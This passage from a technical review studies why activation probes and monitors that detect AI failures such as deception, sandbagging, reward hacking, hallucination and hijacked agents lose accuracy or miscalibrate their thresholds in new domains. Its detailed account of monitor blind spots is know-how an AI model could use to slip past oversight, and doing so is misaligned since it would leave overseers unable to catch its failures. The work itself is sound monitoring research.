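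error in A + error in B ≥ ½(d_Y − d_X)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_X is the same distance between their activation distributions. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The inequality applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_X. For failure rates of 30% and 2%, d_Y is 0.35. If the activation distributions match perfectly, the errors add up to at least 0.061, a much weaker bound than 0.28. If d_X is 0.1, the bound falls to 0.031, and once d_X reaches 0.35, the inequality no longer constrains the errors.

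These bounds apply only if the monitor has no information about the domain. An operator who knows the domain could set a lower threshold in A than in B and, in principle, make no errors in either. Matching the distributions was meant to make one threshold work everywhere, but avoiding these errors now requires a different threshold for each domain.

### When the domain and failure directions overlap

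Overlapping representations, like unequal failure rates, can cause the signal to be lost. A network often represents several properties along directions that are not perpendicular, so removing one weakens the others. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the exact effect for two directions whose cosine is ρ. Removing one by orthogonal projection leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. An oblique projection can keep the other direction intact, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

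The amplification also applies to noise, so it does not help a linear probe. The table assumes that failure and benign runs start two standard deviations apart and that noise is equal in all directions.

| Cosine between failure and domain directions | Minimum amplification | Separation left, in noise units | AUROC within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
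| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Removing one feature does little damage to another that overlaps with it moderately, but damages it severely if the overlap is strong. Samanta and colleagues measured the extreme case, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions, using small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Using LEACE to remove one of the two features reduced its AUROC from 0.853 to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the reconstruction error for the other, from 0.020 to 0.044.

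Different failure rates create an overlap even if the domain and failure directions are perpendicular to begin with. If the benign means differ by D, LEACE removes the direction

δ = D + (π_A − π_B)v

With failure rates of 30% and 2%, and v of length 2 as in the table, δ has a component of length 0.56 along v. If D has length 3, this component has little effect, and the AUROC within each domain stays at 0.92. If D has length 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.83. If D is zero, meaning the domains differ only in how often the model fails, δ points exactly along v and LEACE deletes the failure signal completely.

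Subtracting each domain's mean would leave the AUROC within a domain at 0.92 in all three cases if the probe's direction stayed fixed. This is an advantage over LEACE for an operator who knows the domain and needs only a ranking within it.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) note in *MANCE* that developers often do not know which other properties overlap with the one they are removing. Their method allows edits only along directions in which nearby natural activations already vary, which is meant to damage fewer of these other properties. Monitor developers have an easier task in one respect, because they know which property to protect and have labels for it in at least some of the training runs.

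### Applying a correction in a new domain

Developers can also use regression to remove the effects of measurable features such as length, which often differ between domains. This correction may fail in a domain it was not fitted on. Suppose that each extra 1,000 tokens raises an activation coordinate by 0.5 in coding runs but only 0.1 in medical conversations. Applied to medical conversations, the coding correction subtracts 0.5 per 1,000 tokens instead of 0.1. The coordinate then falls by 0.4 for each extra 1,000 tokens, so length affects it four times as strongly as before, in the opposite direction. Unlike a domain offset, this error grows with the length of the run, so it can change how the monitor ranks runs within the new domain.

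Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, state this as a lemma. Let X_T hold the measured features in the new domain, and let B_S and B_T be the regression coefficients that predict activations from them in the original and new domains. The corrected activations are then

R_T = R*_T + X_T(B_T − B_S)

where R*_T is what a correction fitted in the new domain would have produced. The last term is the error. The lemma is plain algebra and holds for any data, but it does not determine whether the error will help or hurt a probe.

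Gulati and Wunder trained probes on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, to predict whether a model had answered correctly. They trained one set of probes on the original activations and another on activations with seven surface features regressed out, including the solution's length and digit count. They then tested both sets on the harder MATH dataset. The table shows how much AUROC each probe lost relative to a probe of the same kind trained on MATH.

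| Model | Original activations | Surface features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.106 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.125 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.270 | 0.405 |

Removing surface features, which was meant to stop the probes from relying on shortcuts, made them transfer worse on all three models. When transferring from GSM8K to MATH, the corrected probe's AUROC on Llama was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. From MATH to GSM8K, the corrected probes scored only 0.006 to 0.045 below the uncorrected ones.

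The lemma is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it, because the models' numerical precision and maximum answer length also changed between the datasets. Regression may also have removed useful information about correctness. A more direct test, which Gulati and Wunder did not run, would be to refit the correction on MATH while keeping the same probe. This would not require failure labels, since the regression uses only activations and surface features. But without labels, the new coefficients could absorb some of the failure signal if, for example, failing runs tend to be longer.

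LEACE has a similar limitation. An eraser fitted on coding and banking removes the direction that separates those two domains. If medical conversations differ from both in some other direction, that difference stays in the activations.

### Subtracting the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, avoid fitting a domain correction at all. Their detector, QAOD, looks for hallucinations, meaning answers with false or unsupported content. It takes the model's activation at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A, and removes from the answer the part that lies along the question:

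v⊥ = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / |h_Q|²] h_Q

The correction assumes that much of the variation between domains comes from the question's topic. It is different for every run and uses no domain labels or domain means, so it does not depend on how often the model hallucinates in a domain and does not force domains with different hallucination rates to have the same average activation.

After this step, QAOD selects the layers and coordinates that best separate true answers from hallucinations in the training data. A small neural network then makes the prediction. Yao and colleagues trained QAOD on three general-knowledge datasets and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares its AUROC on BioASQ with that of SAPLMA, an established probe that uses only the answer's activation.

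| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | QAOD, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | QAOD, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

When tested on BioASQ, QAOD lost one to three AUROC points if it was trained on BioASQ itself but gained 13 to 21 if it was trained on other domains. Each AUROC is computed within a single domain, so a smaller domain offset cannot explain the gain. The subtraction and feature selection must have given the detector a signal that transferred better across domains.

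The subtraction accounts for only part of QAOD's gain over SAPLMA. When Yao and colleagues kept QAOD's selection of layers and coordinates but used the whole answer activation, the AUROC was 0.66 on Qwen3 14B and 0.72 on Qwen3 30B, which is about half the gain on the first model and more than half on the second. Removing a random direction instead of the question's gave 0.64 and 0.73, so the choice of direction matters. A detector that used only the question's activation reached 0.71 and 0.73, which suggests that some questions are more likely to produce hallucinations regardless of the answer.

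Yao and colleagues also measured how closely the activations aligned with the domain and with hallucination, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all layers of Qwen3 14B, the subtraction reduced alignment with the domain from 0.207 to 0.114, but it also reduced alignment with hallucination from 0.099 to 0.068. On Qwen3 30B, alignment with the domain fell from 0.269 to 0.149, while alignment with hallucination fell only from 0.083 to 0.080. After QAOD selected its layers and coordinates, alignment with hallucination was slightly higher with the subtraction than without it on the 14B model, and clearly higher on the 30B model.

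The question can also contain useful evidence. A version of QAOD that kept the question's activation alongside v⊥ did better when trained on BioASQ, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but transferred less well from general questions on all four models. The same trade-off could arise in a safety monitor. For an agent, the task description could take the place of the question, but a description that mentions editable tests is also evidence that the agent might rig them. Yao and colleagues tested only factual question answering, so it is unknown whether the subtraction would preserve signs of reward hacking or deception.

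## Transfer studies in which the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Sometimes a probe ranks the runs in a new domain well without correction, and only its threshold is wrong. Several studies have measured this by fitting a detector and a threshold on one kind of data and applying both to another. Some also tried to fix the threshold using unlabelled data from the new domain, with mixed results.

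### Thresholds across 20 compliance domains

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, trained difference-in-means probes to detect rule violations in 20 domains, including European data protection law, US health privacy rules and the content policies of online platforms. Each case paired a rule with a scenario, and half the cases in every domain were violations. The probes read activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at the last token of the case. The researchers then applied each domain's probe and threshold to the other 19 domains, for a total of 380 ordered pairs of domains.

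| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False-positive rate at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% (median), 26–31% (95th percentile) |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the classes | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Average error of predicted probabilities | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The ranking got only slightly worse, and even the worst pair had an AUROC of about 0.79. The threshold still worked in a typical pair but failed badly in some. Unequal failure rates cannot explain this, because the false-positive rate counts only compliant cases. In the simple score model, a false-positive rate of 26% means that compliant cases score one standard deviation higher in the new domain than in the old one. The median rate of 7% corresponds to a shift of 0.17 standard deviations.

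Small samples account for some of the spread. Even the larger domains had only 100 compliant cases for setting the threshold and 100 for testing it. With samples this small, chance alone would push the false-positive rate above about 11% in one pair in twenty, which is far below 26%.

The ranking transfers because the 20 probes point in nearly the same direction. One probe trained on all the domains together had an AUROC of 0.953, matching the 20 separate probes. But this direction does not measure whether a case breaks its rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rules and retrained the probes, the AUROC was 0.955. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews reached 0.914. Sadhu and colleagues also wrote 800 cases in which every scenario is a violation under one rule and compliant under another, and the probe's AUROC on these was 0.501, about chance. The probe seems to detect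 scenarios that sound like violations, and violations evidently sound similar in most domains.

A bag-of-words model, which sees only how often each word occurs, can do about as well as the activation probe on average. In a separate test, the researchers trained on ten of eleven datasets of compliance and safety examples and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Both models had an average AUROC of 0.728, but their scores differed widely on individual datasets. On the 20-domain benchmark, the probe scored 0.783 and the bag-of-words model 0.523, while on a set of legal questions they scored 0.549 and 0.865. In transfer between compliance and safety data, the average AUROC fell to about chance.

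The 0.943 is also less impressive than it looks, because choosing the best of 17 layers gave even random directions an average AUROC of 0.714 on the compliance benchmark.

### Reusing a probe on a new model or dataset

A change of model can shift scores just as a change of domain does. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

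The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A 30° rotation alone would leave a probe with 87% of the separation (the cosine of 30°), which would lower a high AUROC only slightly. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

The default threshold transferred less well than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

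Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench caused a larger failure. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. An offset alone cannot explain this, because the base models' AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench.

Overfitting may have contributed too. The probe's default threshold caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, so the 90% threshold must have been stricter than the default. With an AUROC of about 0.9, a threshold that catches 90% of unseen harmful prompts would normally be more lenient than the default, so Tsatsos probably set the 90% threshold on the same 450 prompts that trained the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can fit so few prompts almost perfectly and give them more extreme scores than it gives new prompts. The result is a good reason to recalibrate, but it doesn't measure how far the two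 datasets' scores differ.

### Removing an offset when the classes are balanced

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, trained probes on Gemma-2, an open-weight model from Google, to distinguish three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. In one setting, a system prompt gave the model a persona that matched one of the three. In the other, the model had no persona, and only the situation pressured it to agree.

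Probes trained and tested without personas were 96.7% accurate at layer 18 and 100% accurate at later layers. Transfer between prompts with and without personas was worse at first, because the persona prompts shifted the activations. After Jain and colleagues removed this shift, transfer accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, where random guessing would give 33%. The remaining errors suggest that the two settings also use somewhat different directions.

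Removing the offset by subtracting each setting's mean is safe if each kind of sycophancy is equally common in both settings. The mean activation in setting d is

M_d = a_d + p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

where a_d is now the setting's offset as a vector, p₁ to p₃ are the shares of the three kinds, and v₁ to v₃ are their effects on the activations. If the shares are the same in both settings, the last three terms are too, and subtracting the means removes only the difference in offset.

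The persona data are balanced because each of the 948 situations appears once with every persona. Subtracting the mean would be harmless if the persona-free data contained equal shares of each kind of sycophancy. If 60% of those situations had led to flattery, the subtraction would have moved all of them away from the flattery direction, just as a high failure rate lowers every normalised score in a domain. The task was also easier to balance than a monitor's because it required telling kinds of sycophancy apart rather than detecting sycophancy among ordinary replies.

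### Matching the old alert rate

The remaining studies concern detectors that do not read activations. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to recognise hijacked agents from records of their tool calls. Their main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic runs from five domains, and no tool appears in more than one. They trained each detector on four domains, set its threshold to catch 80% of the training attacks, and tested it on the fifth.

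One detector, a small transformer that reads an embedding of each step, kept most of its ranking ability in the held-out domains, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.998 on a standard test set. However, in medicine, coding and web browsing, harmless runs scored 5.2 to 7.4 logits higher than harmless training runs. (Logits measure log-odds, so a rise of 5 multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by about 150.) The false-positive rate there rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In banking and email, the detector instead missed more attacks at its threshold, and recall fell from about 80% to 34.5% and 62% respectively.

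A simpler detector shows how such an offset can arise. It is a logistic regression on general features of an agent's behaviour and on how often the agent calls each tool. In a held-out domain every tool is new, so the counts of all known tools are zero. The regression measures each count relative to its training average, so these zeros shift every run's score by the same amount, whether or not the run was hijacked. The shift added 1.7 to 1.9 logits, and the false-positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

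A recurrent neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls had a similar problem, because its training data never included the token for an unknown tool. Replacing a random 20% of the tools with this token during training largely fixed the threshold problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name at test time, the original network flagged 74% of harmless runs, while the retrained one flagged at most 7%. Developers can prevent an offset this way without data from the new domain, but they have to know what causes it.

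The researchers also tried to correct the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain. For each domain, they chose a threshold that flagged the same share of runs as on the standard test set. This worked fairly well for the logistic regression, whose false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%.

That success depended on the attack rate staying similar. About half the runs in the standard test set were attacks, and the logistic regression flagged about 48% of all runs. Attacks also made up 40% to 52% of the runs in each held-out domain, so 48% was still a reasonable share to flag. If only 2% of the new runs had been attacks, flagging 48% of them would have included at least 47% of the harmless runs.

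Abbasi and colleagues also calculated the recurrent network's recall if 2% of runs were attacks. It was only 12% to 27% in the held-out domains, compared with 68% on the standard test set, partly because of the low attack rate. The network flags about 36% of runs on the standard test set, but the same threshold would flag only 5.8% with 2% attacks, so matching the alert rate allows far fewer alerts.

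The other reason is that the network had become much worse at ranking runs. The table estimates recall from the network's AUROC, assuming normally distributed scores and a threshold that flags 36% of runs in the first case and 5.8% in the second.

| Domains | AUROC | Recall when about half of runs are attacks | Recall when 2% of runs are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 0.94 | 68% | 68% |
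| Held-out domains | 0.64–0.74 | 45–56% | 14–24% |

The estimates in the bottom right cell are close to the measured 12% to 27%. The network would have kept 68% recall with its original ranking, even with fewer alerts, but with the poorer ranking, most of the few remaining alerts are for harmless runs. A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless runs would have made this loss look much smaller.

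No threshold helps if the ranking is completely lost. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. It was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, and it ranked AgentDojo runs well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, its built-in rule, which flags a run if any action looks suspicious, flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. AgentDrift's harmless runs include deliberately difficult ones, which may account for part of the gap.

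### Correcting for a change in the failure rate

Matching the old alert rate assumes that the failure rate has not changed. A different unlabelled method, label-shift correction, assumes that only the failure rate has changed. It treats the scores as probabilities and repeats two steps:

1. Average the probabilities in the new domain to estimate its failure rate.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to replace the old failure rate with this estimate in every probability.

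When the estimate stops changing, it is the failure rate that best fits the new scores, provided that benign and failing runs still score as they did before. A domain offset breaks this assumption, and the method may then overestimate the failure rate and raise every probability further.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this method on language models used as judges. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, so the rate that could change was the share of correct answers. The main experiment covered eight judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. It measured 448 transfers from one task to another with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), where lower is better.

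The table compares four corrections with the judges' raw probabilities. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-odds by one number, which makes a judge more or less confident. Platt scaling also adds a constant.

| Correction | Data used from the new task | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling fitted on the old task | None | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, plus label-shift correction | 16 unlabelled scores | +0.023 | 49% |
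| Temperature scaling fitted on all other tasks | None | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling fitted on the new task | 16 labelled answers | −0.171 | 9% |

Label-shift correction was the only method that made the scores worse on average, though the interval for the change, −0.050 to +0.088, includes zero. It helped in simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true share would have lowered it to 0.173. No method helped in simulations that reversed the relation between the judges' scores and correctness.

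Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, had practically no effect. A simple text classifier could usually tell the two tasks apart perfectly, so no old examples resembled the new ones enough to be given more weight.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method that works without labels can guarantee accurate probabilities unless it makes further assumptions. If two domains produce identical answers and identical judge scores, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other, any such method must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

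Their experiment is weaker evidence about domain offsets. The best corrections used temperature scaling, which cannot add or remove an offset, so the judges' main problem may have been overconfidence. The judges also ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, and each transfer had only 24 test answers.

### Log anomalies that look normal

*Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure for a language model that finds anomalies in computer logs. They trained the model on logs from three supercomputers and tested it on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system. A threshold chosen on the supercomputer logs did not transfer, and neither did thresholds aligned to the unlabelled HDFS scores, so they kept the default threshold of 0.5.

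The model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, was 88% to 99% on the supercomputer logs and 43% on HDFS. Among HDFS predictions made with at least 90% confidence, it missed 2,105 anomalies and raised 84 false alarms. Its AUROC on HDFS was 0.75, so a random normal session would get a higher anomaly score than a random anomalous one a quarter of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more anomalies but also raise many false alarms.

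Betthauser and colleagues also adjusted the model's probabilities with temperature scaling on separate supercomputer and security logs. This removed almost all the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses. Temperature scaling makes predictions more or less confident without changing their order, so it could not rank the missed anomalies above normal sessions.

### When unlabelled scores are enough

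The unlabelled corrections worked when one thing had changed and the method was designed for that change. In the sycophancy study, the offset differed between settings, and the subtraction is harmless if the mix of classes stayed the same. For the logistic regression on tool calls, the largest change was again an offset, and the share of attacks stayed near half. In the judge simulations, only the share of correct answers changed, as label-shift correction assumes.

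The method failed on changes it did not allow for. The recurrent network and the log model had both become worse at ranking, which adjusting the threshold cannot fix. The judges' real tasks differed in more than the share of correct answers, so a method that attributed every change in the scores to that share made many of the judges worse.

An operator usually cannot tell from scores alone which situation applies. In the compliance study, subtracting each domain's mean would probably have corrected many of the thresholds, because half the cases in every domain were violations. But an operator could not see from those scores that the subtraction would be unsuitable for real traffic where 30% of runs fail in one domain and 2% in another. To choose a correction for that traffic, the operator needs some known benign runs from each domain or a few failure labels.

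## Transfer studies in which the signal itself changes

A probe may stop ranking failing runs above benign ones in a new domain because failure moves the activations in a different direction there. Failing and benign runs then hardly differ along the probe's direction, so adjusting its scores cannot help.

### Two domains in a plane

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Benign runs average (0, 0) in domain A and (0, 3) in domain B. Failure raises both coordinates by 1.41 in A, but in B it raises the horizontal coordinate by 1.41 and lowers the vertical one by 1.41.

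A difference-in-means probe trained on A gives the two coordinates equal weight, and its AUROC in A is 0.92. In B, the rise in one coordinate cancels the fall in the other, so failing and benign runs have the same distribution of scores and the AUROC is 0.5.

A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of benign runs in A and 68% of each kind of run in B. Subtracting B's benign mean reduces both of B's rates to 5%, so the false-positive rate matches A's, but recall is only 5%. No other formula applied to the score would separate the two kinds of run, because the information that distinguishes them is perpendicular to the probe and doesn't affect the score.

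Smaller changes in direction do less damage. If the noise is equal in all directions, rotating the signal multiplies the separation by the cosine of the angle, so a 60° rotation halves the separation and lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Beyond 90°, failing runs score lower than benign ones on average. Reversing the sign of the score would then help, but an operator without labels wouldn't know to do it.

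Training a probe on several domains can help because it changes the probe's direction, and therefore how the probe ranks runs within a domain. The table shows three probes for the example, each trained on equal numbers of failing and benign runs from each of its training domains.

| Training data | Score | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (horizontal + vertical) / √2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
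| B | (horizontal − vertical) / √2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A and B | horizontal | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the joint data, the vertical effects of failure cancel and the horizontal ones remain. The joint probe works in both domains but loses some accuracy in each. A developer could get the same probe from A's data alone by discarding the vertical coordinate before training. The hard part of this approach, called subspace selection, is knowing what to discard without labels from B.

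The choice of axes is arbitrary, so the same data can be described as one shared signal or two unrelated ones. With the current axes, the horizontal coordinate looks like a signal that both domains share. If we rotate the axes by 45°, failure in A moves activations along one axis and failure in B moves them along the other, and the joint probe adds the two signals together. Distinguishing between these descriptions requires data from a third domain. The joint probe should work there if the signal is shared, and do no better than chance if every domain has its own signal.

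### Evidence for domain-specific signals

Most research on this question concerns truthfulness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly, using three open-weight models and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In their main experiment, on Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and each transferred well to the other's dataset. The biology and mathematics probes transferred poorly.

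They then tested whether each task's direction could be recovered from the other six tasks. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, even with the weights fitted to the seventh task. A more flexible detector with 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

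More cautious thresholds let fewer wrong answers pass as correct, but they also rejected more correct answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of wrong answers in a new task to pass. With default thresholds, the probes passed 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of correct ones. The most cautious method passed 9% of wrong answers and 24% of correct ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual neurons instead of whole activation vectors. Earlier work had found that under 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons could predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained sparse classifiers, which give most neurons a weight of zero, on six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer between law and science was a partial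 exception, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some classifiers did worse than chance (0.5) in a new domain. On one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions.

These results don't show that each domain has its own hallucination mechanism. Each classifier's neurons were selected from hundreds of thousands using at most 1,000 questions per domain, and the selection was unstable even within a domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons used by either of two classifiers were used by both. They also counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including mistakes in judging the sentiment of financial news or finding vulnerabilities in code. If a model is wrong more often when it answers "yes", a classifier can succeed by detecting "yes". It would then tend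 to flag correct answers instead of errors in a domain where most errors are "no" answers. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured the shift between the average activations for factual and hallucinated answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both kinds of answer, so the models read the answers instead of writing them. A regularised linear probe had an AUROC of 0.952, but removing this single shift reduced detection to chance.

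Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, by question category and found that the shift pointed in nearly the same direction in both halves, with an average cosine of 0.849. Between datasets, the average cosine was only 0.116. Across six transfers from one dataset to another, a larger cosine went with a higher AUROC (correlation 0.86). Mistral-7B probes adapted with 500 examples from the new dataset had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset.

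Lee and colleagues take the gap between 0.849 and 0.116 as evidence that datasets contain different types of hallucination. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and writing style, so a probe that had learned those features would produce the same gap. A small pilot supports this doubt. The researchers kept the TruthfulQA questions, and therefore the subject, but had Qwen2.5-7B write its own answers. The direction from the supplied answers then had an AUROC of 0.477, and its cosine with the direction for the model's own answers was −0.095.

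### Evidence for a shared signal

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and domain-specific directions coexist. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements were labeled as lies and false ones as honest. A probe for factual truth could hardly succeed on that set. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each as the best individual probe.

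To find general directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on data from every domain, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain. After removing the directions common to all or several domains, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

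They also explain why a low cosine is weak evidence of different signals. Their activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in directions where activations hardly vary and still give almost the same scores. Weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data fixes this:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

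This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Its close relation to AUROC isn't surprising, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It can't replace labels, because calculating it requires a probe trained in the new domain.

The relation between domains can also differ between the base and chat versions of a model. Probes trained on factual statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

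Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, improved transfer without changing the failing and benign runs used to fit the probe. They trained it on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on reports that could conceal insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They represented each activation by its first 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. They then selected components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset.

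| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activation coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On average, the search needed only 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested each selection on examples kept out of the search, so overfitting doesn't explain the gain. The result shows that the role-play data contain a direction that transfers, but the search used labels from the target dataset to find it, and a developer with those labels could train a probe on them directly.

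The method in the second row of the table needs no target data. A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the label-based selection on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the components with the most variance worked much worse on both.

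Choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive examples in the target data did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes well in both domains but in opposite directions, like the vertical coordinate in the example. Subspace selection is meant to keep components in which failure has the same effect in every domain, whereas erasure removes directions that reveal the domain, regardless of how failure affects activations along them.

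Another way to align the signals is to change the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on true and false statements, given either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements stood alone. With the question added, its AUROC on the facts was 0.96. The question also changed the activations. For simple facts, the probes trained with and without it were almost perpendicular at some layers, so a developer who adds such a question needs to retrain the probe.

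Even with the question, transfer failed on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained for that task reached 0.82. Transfer also depended on the layer. A probe trained on simple facts ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but ranked them well in the middle layers. Studies that probe different layers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

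*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies in one domain (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. With 12 facts in each domain, the AUROC was 1.0 for all six transfers. This perfect result is one of the hardest to interpret, because every lie followed a long role-play instruction and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

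A later experiment in the study replaced the role-play with a bluffing game. Probes transferred between the two formats with an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so they did not depend entirely on one template. But both formats tell the model to play a game, and a probe could detect that instruction. Prompt length may also have contributed to the transfer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the lies, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, another small model, fell from 0.96 to near zero. Phi-3 reacted strongly to the padding, so this test is also inconclusive.

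### Weighing the two readings

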